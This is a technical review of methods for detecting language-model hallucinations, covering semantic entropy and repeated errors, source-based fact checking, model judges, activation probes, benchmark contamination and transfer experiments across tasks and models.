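Ten identical answers have a semantic entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong, so a filter based on it passes them either way. *Semantic Energy* (2025) makes the same point with five samples. How much this matters depends on how often models repeat their mistakes, and estimates vary widely. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, ran Llama 3 8B ten times per question on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. For about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten outputs were identical. *HACK* (2025) considers only hallucinations on questions the model can answer correctly. Between 9% and 43% of these had high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

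Li, Dai and Li then retrained models to vary their answers more, hoping they would repeat the same errors less often. On trivia questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy for Qwen2.5 7B rose from 0.732 to 0.839. But ordinary retraining had already raised it to 0.803, so about two-thirds of the gain may have little to do with variety. The method also works only for people who can retrain the model.

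In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse detectors do on repeated errors. They gave four small models questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B write one token at a time. LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B are diffusion models, which start with a masked answer and fill in the tokens over many steps. Each model answered each question three times, with only the random seed changed. The researchers counted a hallucination when none of a model's three answers to a question contained the correct one.

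The researchers sorted these hallucinations into repeated errors ("Ghosts"), in which at least two of the three wrong answers match, and varying errors ("Flickering"), in which all three differ. In one repeated error, LLaDA answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport the footballer Masahito Noto plays. The researchers then measured how well disagreement among the three answers separated each group from correct answers. For varying errors, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.96 across the 12 combinations of model and question set. For repeated errors, it was between 0.34 and 0.55, roughly at or below the level of guessing. An AUROC of 0.34 means that the three answers usually agreed more when the model made a repeated error than when it was correct.

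This comparison is largely circular, as Darshan and colleagues acknowledge. They sorted the errors by how much the answers agreed, then tested a detector that measures the same agreement. The statistic used for sorting and the detector's score had a correlation between −0.94 and −1.00, so the design largely produced the gap of 0.35 to 0.46 between the two groups. The researchers treat the gap as a description of agreement-based detectors, not as independent evidence that repeated errors are harder to detect.

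They tried several ways of removing the overlap:

- **Other measures of variation.** They kept the two groups but scored the full responses by shared words or by similarity of meaning. The gap shrank to between 0.13 and 0.29 for words and between 0.08 and 0.26 for meaning, and remained above zero in all 12 combinations.
- **Separate answers.** For 50 questions from each set, LLaDA gave 18 answers. Half of them decided the group and the other half supplied the score. The gap in shared words was 0.31 on TriviaQA, 0.14 on HotpotQA and 0.07 on PopQA. In meaning, the PopQA gap was only 0.02.
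- **A single answer.** Diffusion models leave a record of how confident they were in each token as they filled it in. A small classifier trained on this record had no information about the other answers. The gap for LLaDA was between 0.09 and 0.12. For Dream it was between 0.04 and 0.16, and only the largest of its three values was statistically significant.

The first control still measures variation among the same three answers, so it removes only part of the circularity. The other two are stricter but cover only one or two unusual models. Together, the three controls make it likely that repeated errors are also somewhat harder to detect by other means, but that the difference is much smaller than in the raw numbers. In the single-answer test, the AUROC for repeated errors was between 0.60 and 0.79, so they were still partly detectable. The raw numbers are still the relevant ones for an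 operator whose filter works by agreement, because such a filter will miss repeated errors almost by definition.

The share of repeated errors ranged from 16% of hallucinations (Dream on PopQA) to 77% (LLaDA on TriviaQA). If $g$ is this share, and $A_r$ and $A_v$ are the AUROCs for repeated and varying errors, the overall figure is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = g\,A_r + (1-g)\,A_v$$

The table shows the effect on TriviaQA. The second column uses the study's main rule, which compares the words in the answers. The third uses the stricter rule from semantic entropy, which requires each answer to imply the other. The last column follows from the formula and the main rule.

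| Model | Repeated errors, by words | Repeated errors, by meaning | AUROC, repeated | AUROC, varying | AUROC, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 77% | 44% | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 42% | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 41% | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Dream 7B | 30% | 20% | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The detector scores much higher on Dream than on LLaDA because Dream repeats its errors less often. It is no better at catching Dream's repeated errors and is worse at catching the varying ones. Replacing one model with the other could therefore change the detector's score by 0.16, even with the same detector and questions.

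The same question can also produce different kinds of error in different models. Asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers. Both models hallucinated on 347 of their shared questions. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated the same wrong answer while Dream's wrong answers varied. The reverse happened on only 17. The researchers found that the popularity of the subject didn't explain which errors repeated.

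The exact shares are somewhat uncertain. Under the stricter rule, they ranged from 7% to 56% across all 12 combinations, rather than from 16% to 77%. Three answers are also a small sample. When the researchers sorted LLaDA's errors again using 18 answers, about 79% stayed in the same group. Some of the "errors" are also not hallucinations in the sense used here. In one of the repeated errors listed for Llama, the model answered three times that it could not determine which cathedral the question meant.

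In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that failing to separate wrong answers from admissions of doubt distorts much of the research. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions, rephrased each question up to 30 ways, and varied the instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the original error a "semantic illusion". If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a "confabulation", which is almost the reverse of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by the word. A confabulation in this newer sense need not be a repeated answer, because the model can give different wrong answers to different versions of the question.

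In one of their experiments, the models were allowed to say "I don't know". Persistent errors fell from 36% of all incorrect responses to 4%, and expressions of doubt rose from 2% to 32%. On average, the seven detectors based on uncertainty missed 34% of the persistent errors before this change and 50% of the few that remained afterwards. Their miss rate for errors that rephrasing could fix stayed at 36%. Results differed greatly between the detectors (the standard deviation was 34 percentage points), so the average describes none of them well. Still, the increase in missed persistent errors makes sense, because a model that declines to answer when it is unsure avoids the errors that an uncertainty detector would have found most easily. If larger models behave in the same way, this kind of detector will become less useful as the trend towards declining more often makes models more accurate.

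### Checking claims against sources

A source check doesn't depend on how sure the model was. It compares the answer with a document or with search results, so a wrong answer that the model would repeat ten times is no harder to catch than any other. Kim and colleagues' results fit this: methods that used external knowledge flagged persistent errors and fixable ones at similar rates. (They also flagged expressions of doubt about as often, which an operator would probably not want.)

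A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so most source checks begin by splitting it up. *FActScore* (2023) introduced a widely used method in which a language model breaks the answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. If an answer contains $n$ facts and the source supports $s$ of them, the answer's score is $s/n$. The score doesn't measure what the answer leaves out, so a model can raise it by writing less.

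Researchers still use this procedure. *It's All Training* (2026) asked models about 500 subjects with Wikipedia articles. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, split each response into claims, usually 5 to 25, such as "Scipio Africanus was a Roman general". It then checked each claim against the subject's article and marked the claim supported, contradicted or inconclusive.

Source checks give the same inconclusive verdict to invented claims and to true claims that the source doesn't mention. Suppose a summary of the article about the Ebola vaccine claims that the FDA approved the vaccine, that this happened in 2019, that Merck makes it, and that a trial among 9,000 Norwegian nurses found it 99% effective. The article supports the first two claims and doesn't mention the others, so the score is 50%, and the true claim about Merck gets the same verdict as the invented trial. If the checker uses Wikipedia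 instead, it will probably find Merck, and the score rises to 75%. The trial stays inconclusive because articles don't normally report that a particular trial never took place. True facts too obscure for the source also stay inconclusive, so a filter has to either block many true claims along with the invented ones or let both through.

Manakul and colleagues describe this as a general limit, since a checker can judge a claim only against what its database contains. But a suitable source helps a great deal. When they replaced SelfCheckGPT's 20 new answers with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the score on the harder task rose from 53.2 to 65.3, and the correlation with human scores for whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

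Citations can make an answer easier to check because they name its sources, but a cited source may exist and say something else. Checking that a paper exists takes one search, while checking that it supports the claim requires finding the right passage and understanding it. In HalluHard, most of the errors that GPT-5.2 still made on research questions with web search cited real papers, so checking only that the papers existed would not have caught them.

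Splitting an answer into facts and checking each one separately can also miss errors in how the facts are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) discusses a paragraph about Dick Hanley, a name shared by more than one person. Wikipedia supports every fact in the paragraph, so it gets a FActScore of 100%. But the paragraph presents the facts as if they were all about one man, which gives a false account of his life.

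*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the method: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. The second is a particular problem for a filter, because an answer with 19 correct background details and one wrong drug dose scores 95%, and a threshold on the average would let it through. The filter has to act on single claims. Sources also go out of date. A copy of Wikipedia from 2022 would support the claim that the FDA has approved the Ebola vaccine only for adults, which was true then but isn't now.

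A false action report escapes this kind of check altogether, unless the checker has the model's log.

### A second model as judge

In most of these methods, a language model makes the final decision, such as whether two answers mean the same thing or whether a paragraph supports a claim. An operator can also skip the intermediate steps, give a second model the question and the answer, and ask it whether the answer contains a hallucination. This is quick to set up and works for almost any task, but *HalluScan* notes that the judging model also tends to hallucinate.

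The greatest risk is that the judge makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer. Developers train most models on overlapping web text, so a misconception in one model may well be in another. A judge can compare the answer with a source document if it has one, but otherwise it has to rely on what it learned in training. Suppose two judges each pass 10% of false answers. Both would pass 1% of them if their errors were independent, but 10% if they erred on the same answers. There is little direct evidence on where real pairs of models fall between these extremes.

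Agreement between judges is therefore only mildly reassuring. Agnimo and colleagues used a Llama model to label the answers in three of their tests, then repeated the labelling with a Qwen model. The labels matched closely on short answers and on questions about things that don't exist. On long answers, the Qwen model found fewer hallucinations, although the ranking of the answers stayed much the same. That is good enough for their purpose of comparing detectors, but a filter with a fixed threshold would have flagged a different number of answers depending on the judge.

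*HalluScan* tested six detectors, and three of them (a model judge, a check against retrieved text, and semantic entropy) gave higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to wrong ones. This is weak evidence about detectors in general, because the test used only 600 responses from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. But it does show that operators should test a detector on labelled answers before using it, even if the detector needs no training.

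The broadest comparison of these methods is a 2025 study from the University of Southern California and Apple. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested six groups of metrics:

- overlap in words between the answer and a reference text;
- similarity in meaning between the two;
- UniEval, a trained model that scores consistency with the facts and the source;
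- Q², which writes questions about the answer and checks whether the source gives the same replies;
- two classifiers of hallucinated responses, one a trained model called Critic and the other a GPT-4 judge;
- a statistical combination of several of these.

The judge called "GPT-4" was gpt-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. It chose one of five descriptions of how the answer related to the source, and the answer counted as a hallucination if the chosen description said that it contradicted the source or added to it. Under this rule, the sentence about Merck is a hallucination even though it is true.

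The researchers tested how well the metrics matched existing labels on five collections of dialogue and question-answering data. They scored each metric with weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for both hallucinated and correct responses and has a maximum of 1. The judge did best on average, with 0.74, followed by the combination with 0.73. Critic reached 0.67, similarity in meaning 0.66, Q² 0.57 and UniEval's consistency score 0.54.

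Scores vary widely around these averages. Critic scored 0.83 on one set of dialogues and 0.49 on another, although it was trained on dialogue. Q² scored 0.87 on question answering, well above the judge's 0.66, but only 0.40 on one of the dialogue sets. An operator who chose the metric with the highest average would pick the judge, even though Q², near the bottom of the list, does better on question answering.

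UniEval's consistency score reached a misleadingly high F1 of 0.75 on a set of 2,950 responses, close to Critic's 0.77. It flagged 2,949 of the responses, and because about 83% of them were hallucinated, a metric that flags nearly everything was bound to do well. The correlations between metrics were mostly weak, which suggests that they respond to different features of an answer.

In the comparison with existing labels, the dialogue responses came from four older systems such as GPT-2 and T5, and the other hallucinated answers came from ChatGPT. The study's 37 language models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, were not part of that comparison. They wrote new answers, without human labels, for two other datasets, and Kulkarni and colleagues used these answers to see how each metric changed with model size, training and sampling method. Only the judge showed a consistent improvement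 as models grew. Other metrics stayed flat, moved up and down, or got worse.

Some of these conflicts arise when the model declines to answer. Google's Gemma models often declined, and the researchers found that this lowered their scores for similarity in meaning, because "I don't know" shares little with any reference text. A filter based on similarity would therefore have flagged the models' most cautious answers. The same refusals raised their scores from Critic and the judge, which don't count declining as a hallucination.

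## Filters trained on labelled examples and what their scores measure

A trained filter learns from answers that people or other programs have labelled correct or hallucinated. Its makers don't have to specify the signs of an error, because the classifier learns from differences between the two groups. But the groups may also differ in length, wording or authorship, and the classifier will use any of these differences that help it sort the examples.

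### From labelled answers to a filter

Building a trained filter takes five steps:

1. Collect outputs, some correct and some hallucinated.
2. Label each one.
3. Turn each output into numbers, called features. These can be activations, token probabilities or a language model's encoding of the text.
4. Fit a classifier that computes a score from the features.
5. Choose a threshold, using labelled answers that the classifier did not train on.

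One common way to collect false answers is to let a model answer questions freely and look for its mistakes afterwards. Li and colleagues do this in *OpenHalDet*, where GPT-4o-mini compares each answer with reference answers and marks it as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. Abstentions don't count towards a detector's score.

The other way to get labelled examples is to have a model write false answers on request. For *HaluEval* (2023), a widely used collection, ChatGPT followed instructions to produce hallucinated answers, and a filtering step then kept the difficult ones. This is cheap, and the answers need no separate labelling because the model was told to make them false. But an error that a model makes on request may not look like one it makes by accident. The correct answers also come from a different source than the false ones.

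Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, call this property a benchmark's provenance and argue that detector scores from benchmarks with different provenance are hard to compare.

### Probes on activations

The simplest trained detector is a linear probe. Take the activations $h$ of one layer at one token, usually the last token of the answer. Information in these models flows only forwards, so the last token is the only one whose activations can reflect the whole answer. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

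$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $p$ is the probe's estimated probability that the answer is a hallucination. In a toy example, the layer has two numbers, $h = (2, -1)$, and the probe has weights $(0.8, 0.5)$ and constant $-0.3$. The total is $1.6 - 0.5 - 0.3 = 0.8$, which makes $p$ about 0.69. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would flag this answer.

Training chooses the weights and the constant. Let $y_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ has the label "hallucination" and 0 if it has the label "correct". A standard method minimises

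$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \ln p_i + (1 - y_i) \ln (1 - p_i) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum grows quickly when the probe is confident and wrong, and the last term keeps the weights small. The formula contains labels and activations, but only the labels represent whether an answer is true. A real layer has thousands of numbers, often more than there are labelled answers. When it does, a linear probe can nearly always classify its training examples perfectly, even if someone shuffles the labels, so only its score on examples it wasn't trained on means much.

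An early and influential example is SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations). In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They built most of the statements from tables. For example, a true statement gave hydrogen's atomic number as 1, and its false counterpart gave 34, taken from another element's row. A language model processed each statement, and a small neural network learned to classify it as true or false from the model's activations at one layer. This network has three hidden layers, so it can learn more complicated rules than a linear probe.

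Azaria and Mitchell trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't rely on patterns specific to the test topic. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% with OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. The same kind of network reached only 54% with BERT, an older and smaller language model. These are good results for such a simple method, and researchers still use it. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, adapts SAPLMA to multiple-choice questions and picks the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out data.

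The statements in this test came from tables and from ChatGPT, not from the model under study, so Azaria and Mitchell also had OPT-6.7b write 245 sentences, about half of them true. Accuracy at the best layer was 64%. The AUROC was higher, at 0.76, because much of the error came from the threshold. With a cut-off of 0.5, the network classified about 70% of the sentences as true. Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to choose a new cut-off of about 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. The best layer had also changed, from the 20th to the 28th. An operator would need labelled examples of the new sentences to make either adjustment.

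### Classifiers that read the text

A trained filter can also work from the text alone. In a system that answers from documents, the classifier reads the question, the document and the answer together and decides whether the document supports the answer. *Lynx* (2024) describes one such classifier, also called Lynx. Its developers further trained Llama 3 70B, an open model, on 2,400 examples. For each example, GPT-4o wrote an explanation of why the answer did or didn't agree with the document. Lynx learned to produce a similar explanation followed by "PASS" or "FAIL".

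Lynx is therefore similar to the model judges in the previous section, except that it was trained on labelled examples of the errors it should catch. It needs no access to the model that wrote the answer, but it has the usual limits of a source check.

A text classifier can do well in practice. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) compared Lynx with other evaluators, some trained and some not, on six applications that answer from retrieved documents. Some of the evaluators caught wrong answers with consistently high precision and recall.

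### PARALLAX: 22 detectors on six datasets

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) asked how much of the reported progress in detection comes from the way researchers build their test sets. They used 22 methods, six datasets and 12 open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, but they ran the full set of methods only on Llama 3.3 70B. On the other 11 models, they ran four methods on two of the datasets.

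According to the study, four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions) place both the correct answer and the false one in the prompt, so a detector that reads the model's activations can pick up traces of their wording. To measure how much the wording reveals, Hussain and Kantarcioglu computed a word-overlap score, which compares the false answer with the reference answer and gives rarer words more weight. The score uses no information from the model, yet its AUROC on these four datasets ranged from 0.69 to 0.98.

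The other two datasets are RAGTruth and HaluBench, a benchmark from the developers of Lynx. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe both as "live-generated", meaning a model answered freely and its answers were labelled afterwards. In their summary diagram, the overlap score is about 0.50 on both.

The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for the overlap score and five of the methods.

| Method | HaluEval | Legal | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
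|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.69 | not given | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Answer expectation | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

DRIFT, the study's own method, averages the activations over the answer at four of the model's upper layers, takes the difference between each pair of layers, and fits a linear probe to the result. The study's version of SAPLMA is also a linear probe, whereas the original was a neural network.

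The best evidence for the study's main claim is a second run of DRIFT on HaluEval. DRIFT scored 0.96 when the prompt supplied the answers, but 0.62 when the model wrote its own. The fault is in how researchers use HaluEval, not in the collection itself, because they don't have to show the model the false answer. *CHORD* (2026) gives the model only the passage and the question, and keeps the false answer for grading.

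Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that two supervised probes, SAPLMA and DRIFT, still perform well under the study's controls. Both reach about 0.91 on HaluBench and average 0.88 there across the 12 models. They also need little extra computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed, while SelfCheckGPT needs ten more answers. On RAGTruth, the study reports that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57, so none clearly beats guessing.

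Several of these statements don't match the study's own results. The overlap score on HaluBench is 0.77 in the main results, not 0.50, and no overlap score is reported there for RAGTruth. One method scores 0.78 on RAGTruth and another 0.39, both outside the stated range. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in one place and 0.89 in another. An appendix lists TruthfulQA among the live-generated datasets, but the main text puts it in the other group.

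The overlap score requires the reference answer, which a deployed filter doesn't have. The study's formula also gives one score for each pair of answers, but calculating an AUROC requires a score for each answer. If the researchers compared each answer with the reference, every correct answer would match itself perfectly, which would guarantee a high AUROC. The lower AUROCs on MedHallu and TruthfulQA suggest that the researchers did something else, but the formula doesn't show what.

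It is also unclear how many detectors benefited from having the answers in the prompt. On HaluEval, six of the 22 methods scored above 0.85 and one scored 0.69. The other 15 scored between 0.43 and 0.58, even though the wording of the answers was almost enough to identify the hallucinated ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu acknowledge this and say that those methods failed. Leaked answers can therefore explain a few detectors' very high scores on HaluEval, but most detectors made little or no use of them.

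The near-chance result on RAGTruth also deserves some caution. The study held out 100 of its 500 items for testing, and about 31 of those were hallucinated. On a test set that small, a detector that guesses will score between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of samples. Scores between 0.43 and 0.57 are therefore consistent with guessing, but they don't rule out a weak signal.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, did find a signal on RAGTruth. With Llama 2 7B, SAPLMA reached an AUROC of 0.75 and a plain linear probe reached 0.80. Part of this came from the mix of tasks in the dataset, a shortcut that they found explained most of the success of another detector, ReDeEP. Within single tasks, SAPLMA scored only 0.55 to 0.60, while the linear probe scored 0.64 to 0.69. The probe's scores are weak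 but better than guessing, so detecting errors on RAGTruth from activations looks difficult but possible.

### Where HaluBench's false answers come from

The most encouraging score in PARALLAX, 0.91 on HaluBench, is not good evidence that probes catch real hallucinations. According to *Lynx*, which introduced the benchmark, models did not freely write most of its false answers.

HaluBench draws on six sources. Four of them originally had no false answers, so the developers gave GPT-4o a question, its correct answer and the evidence, and asked how to change the answer subtly to make it wrong. The largest part comes from HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the false answers on instruction. Only the RAGTruth part contains mistakes that models made without being told to. It has 900 items, about 6% of the benchmark, and 160 of them are hallucinations.

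The table lists the sources, with the accuracy of Llama 3 70B before and after the training that turned it into Lynx.

| Source | Items | Origin of the false answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 10,000 | ChatGPT, on instruction | 87.0% | 88.4% |
| DROP | 1,000 | GPT-4o altered correct answers | 69.4% | 86.4% |
| FinanceBench | 1,000 | GPT-4o altered correct answers | 72.7% | 81.4% |
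| COVID-QA | 1,000 | GPT-4o altered correct answers | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | GPT-4o altered correct answers | 82.6% | 90.4% |
| RAGTruth | 900 | models' own errors | 83.8% | 80.2% |

About two-thirds of HaluBench therefore comes from HaluEval, the dataset on which PARALLAX found the worst contamination. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results also suggest the connection, since DRIFT, when trained on HaluEval, scored 0.73 on HaluBench but only 0.50 to 0.60 on the other four datasets. In discussing this result, they call HaluEval and HaluBench "the same regime", although they treat them as opposites in the rest of the study. The answer expectation method provides another hint. They say it needs a dataset that supplies the answers, yet it ran on HaluBench and scored 0.97, the highest score there.

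Llama 3.3 came out after both HaluBench and RAGTruth, so the labels in those datasets can't refer to answers it wrote. The probes presumably used Llama's activations as it processed answers from other writers, an approach Gupta and Buscaldi chose on purpose. That can work, but it doesn't test live generation, which PARALLAX set out to do.

The 0.91 shows that a model's activations differ between reading a correct answer and reading one that somebody made wrong. Some of that difference is probably a response to falsehood itself, because GPT-4o's changes were small, and when the false answer is the single word "Rams", as in one of the DROP examples, there is hardly any style to detect. The HaluEval part gives a classifier more cues besides falsehood. Its example of a false answer is a full sentence that places two Manhattan skyscrapers in Albany, and false answers there tend to be longer than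 correct ones. The score can't show how much each kind of signal contributed, and it is a poor guide to how often a probe would catch the errors that a model makes in use. DRIFT's 0.62 on freely written answers to HaluEval questions is probably more relevant to that.

Lynx's results show why the origin of the errors matters. Half of its training examples for each source were answers that GPT-4o had altered. Training raised its accuracy by 8 to 17 percentage points on the four sources with altered answers and by about one point on HaluEval. On RAGTruth, which contains real errors, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, or about 32 answers. Since 740 of the 900 answers in that set are correct, a filter that passed every answer would be 82.2% accurate, slightly better than Lynx. Lynx recognised these errors reasonably well only after its developers added 2,000 RAGTruth examples to the training data, which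 raised its accuracy to 85.8%.

### What separates the two groups

Answer length is the clearest example of a feature that can separate hallucinated answers from faithful ones without any check on whether they are true. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about company filings, with one faithful and one hallucinated answer in each pair. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. No hallucinated answer was shorter than 28 words, while half of the faithful ones had 25 or fewer. A rule that only counted words and flagged every answer of 28 or more would catch every hallucination in the set and pass at least half of the faithful answers.

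*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer in several datasets, and that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated detectors. An operator may therefore reasonably use length as one clue. But a filter that relies on it will miss a new pattern of short false answers, such as a one-word drug name, and its test score won't reveal this weakness if the test and training answers have similar lengths. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with a naive rule of this kind before concluding that it detects anything more.

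It is harder to tell what a probe has learned, because nobody can read its features directly. Researchers usually change one property of the test sentences and check whether the score changes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, did this with negation. They first rebuilt SAPLMA on LLaMA 30B and got results similar to the original, with probes trained on other topics judging 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly. They then turned statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

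Accuracy on the negated science statements was between 37% and 41%. On statements about companies, negation lowered it from 72–77% to 43–56%. If the probes had ignored the word "doesn't", they would have got about 18% of the negated science statements right, because each correct judgement would have become an error. If they had marked every negated statement as false, they would have got about half right. Their accuracy on the science statements was between these two figures, so they responded to negation somehow, but did not reliably reverse their judgements when a statement was negated.

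SAPLMA's training statements contained very few negations, so testing it on negated statements is a small laboratory example of giving a filter a new pattern. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, accuracy on the negated science statements rose only slightly, to between 53% and 60%.

Nothing in the original paper pointed to this failure. Azaria and Mitchell list example sentences with SAPLMA's scores, and two of them contain a negation: "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". The network correctly gave both very low scores, since both are false, but a network that marked down every negated sentence would have done the same.

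Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a known failure in image recognition. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier may learn to recognise the ground, and then call a cow on a beach a camel. They think probes for truth face a worse version of this problem. People can only label statements whose truth they can settle, which excludes most disputed, ambiguous or obscure claims. Among the remaining statements, the true ones are nearly the same as those that are true and commonly believed, those that are true and easy to verify online, and those that are stated in textbooks. A probe that tracked any of these properties would do very well on the test. In practice, a probe for what people commonly believe would let popular myths through, as comparing repeated answers often does.

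One might hope to escape the problem by training without labels. Contrast-consistent search, a method that Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, takes pairs made of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$. It trains a probe so that

$$p(x^+) + p(x^-) \approx 1$$

and so that one of the two values is close to 0. Truth meets both conditions, because exactly one statement in each pair is true. Unfortunately, so does the property of containing no negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on their own pairs, the probes met the conditions almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the model's last layer, the average score was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for statements with one. The procedure includes a step meant to hide the grammatical form of the sentences from the probe, and on these data it didn't work.

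These results don't prove that models lack an internal signal for truth, and later work has improved on these probes. *Truth is Universal* starts from the failure on negated statements and reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. However, that classifier was built to fix a known weakness, and negation is only one of many ways to change a sentence. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested several kinds of probe, including SAPLMA, on altered versions of the statements they were trained on, and concluded that the signal they use depends on superficial resemblance.

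## Transfer experiments across tasks, subjects and models

In a transfer experiment, researchers train a detector in one setting and test it in another. The settings may differ in task, subject or the model that wrote the answers. The researchers compare the detector's score in the new setting with its score on fresh examples from the original one. New settings keep arising after a filter is deployed, so a large gap between the two scores is a reason to distrust the original score.

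A low score in a new setting can also mean that the setting is harder for any detector. Suppose a detector trained on summaries has an AUROC of 0.80 on other summaries and 0.60 on legal questions. If a detector trained on legal questions reaches 0.80 on them, the first one missed available signals and scored 0.20 lower because of its training data. If the second detector also gets only 0.60, training on summaries didn't lower the score. A transfer experiment therefore needs the score of a detector trained and tested within each setting, and published experiments don't always include this for the new setting.

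### Tasks and datasets

Dubanowska and colleagues moved detectors between tasks and between datasets. Their main dataset was RAGTruth, which has 17,790 responses from six models on three tasks: answering everyday questions from short passages, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data ("data-to-text"). In one data-to-text example, the input lists no WiFi for a restaurant in Santa Barbara, but Llama 2 7B wrote that the restaurant offers free WiFi.

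One of the best detectors on RAGTruth was ReDeEP, which Sun and colleagues published in 2025 for systems that answer from documents. Such a model can draw on the document or on what it learned in training, and ReDeEP looks for cases where training overrides the document. It takes two measurements inside the model as it processes each token:

- **Use of the document.** Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and some of them mostly copy. ReDeEP measures how strongly these copying heads attend to the document.
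- **Use of memory.** Feed-forward layers hold much of what a model learned in training. ReDeEP compares the model's predictions before and after such a layer, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

The hallucination score falls as the first measurement rises, and rises with the second. If an article dates a vaccine's approval to 2019 and a feed-forward layer pushes the model towards "2018", the score should rise. ReDeEP doesn't require training a classifier, but users have to choose its settings, and the best ones depend on the dataset.

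On Llama 2 7B's responses, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.73 when it worked on single tokens and 0.75 when it worked on longer chunks. Dubanowska and colleagues compared it with a rule that uses only the task type, labeling every data-to-text response a hallucination and every other response correct. This rule had an AUROC of 0.71.

It does so well because the base rates differ so much. In the test set, about 82% of Llama 2 7B's data-to-text responses contained a hallucination, compared with 35% of its answers to questions and 34% of its summaries. Take 100 responses from each task. The rule catches 82 of the 151 hallucinated responses (54%) and flags 18 of the 149 correct ones (12%). When a detector gives only two possible scores, its AUROC is the average of its recall and one minus its false alarm rate:

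$$\frac{0.54 + (1 - 0.12)}{2} = 0.71$$

Activation-based detectors can easily use the same shortcut. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON data, and a linear probe on Llama 2 7B's last layer identified those prompts perfectly. Within the data-to-text task, where the shortcut is useless, ReDeEP scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing. It scored 0.64 on questions and 0.58 on summaries.

The shortcut also works across models. Its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.81 across the responses of seven models, including GPT-4. A detector that had learned only to recognise the task would therefore pass a transfer test between models on this dataset.

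Dubanowska and colleagues then tested the detectors on SQuAD, where models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The table gives AUROC for Llama 2 7B. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many separate features, some of which people can interpret.

| Detector | RAGTruth, trained or tuned there | SQuAD, trained or tuned there | SQuAD, trained or tuned on RAGTruth |
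|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Sparse autoencoder probe | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | not given | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

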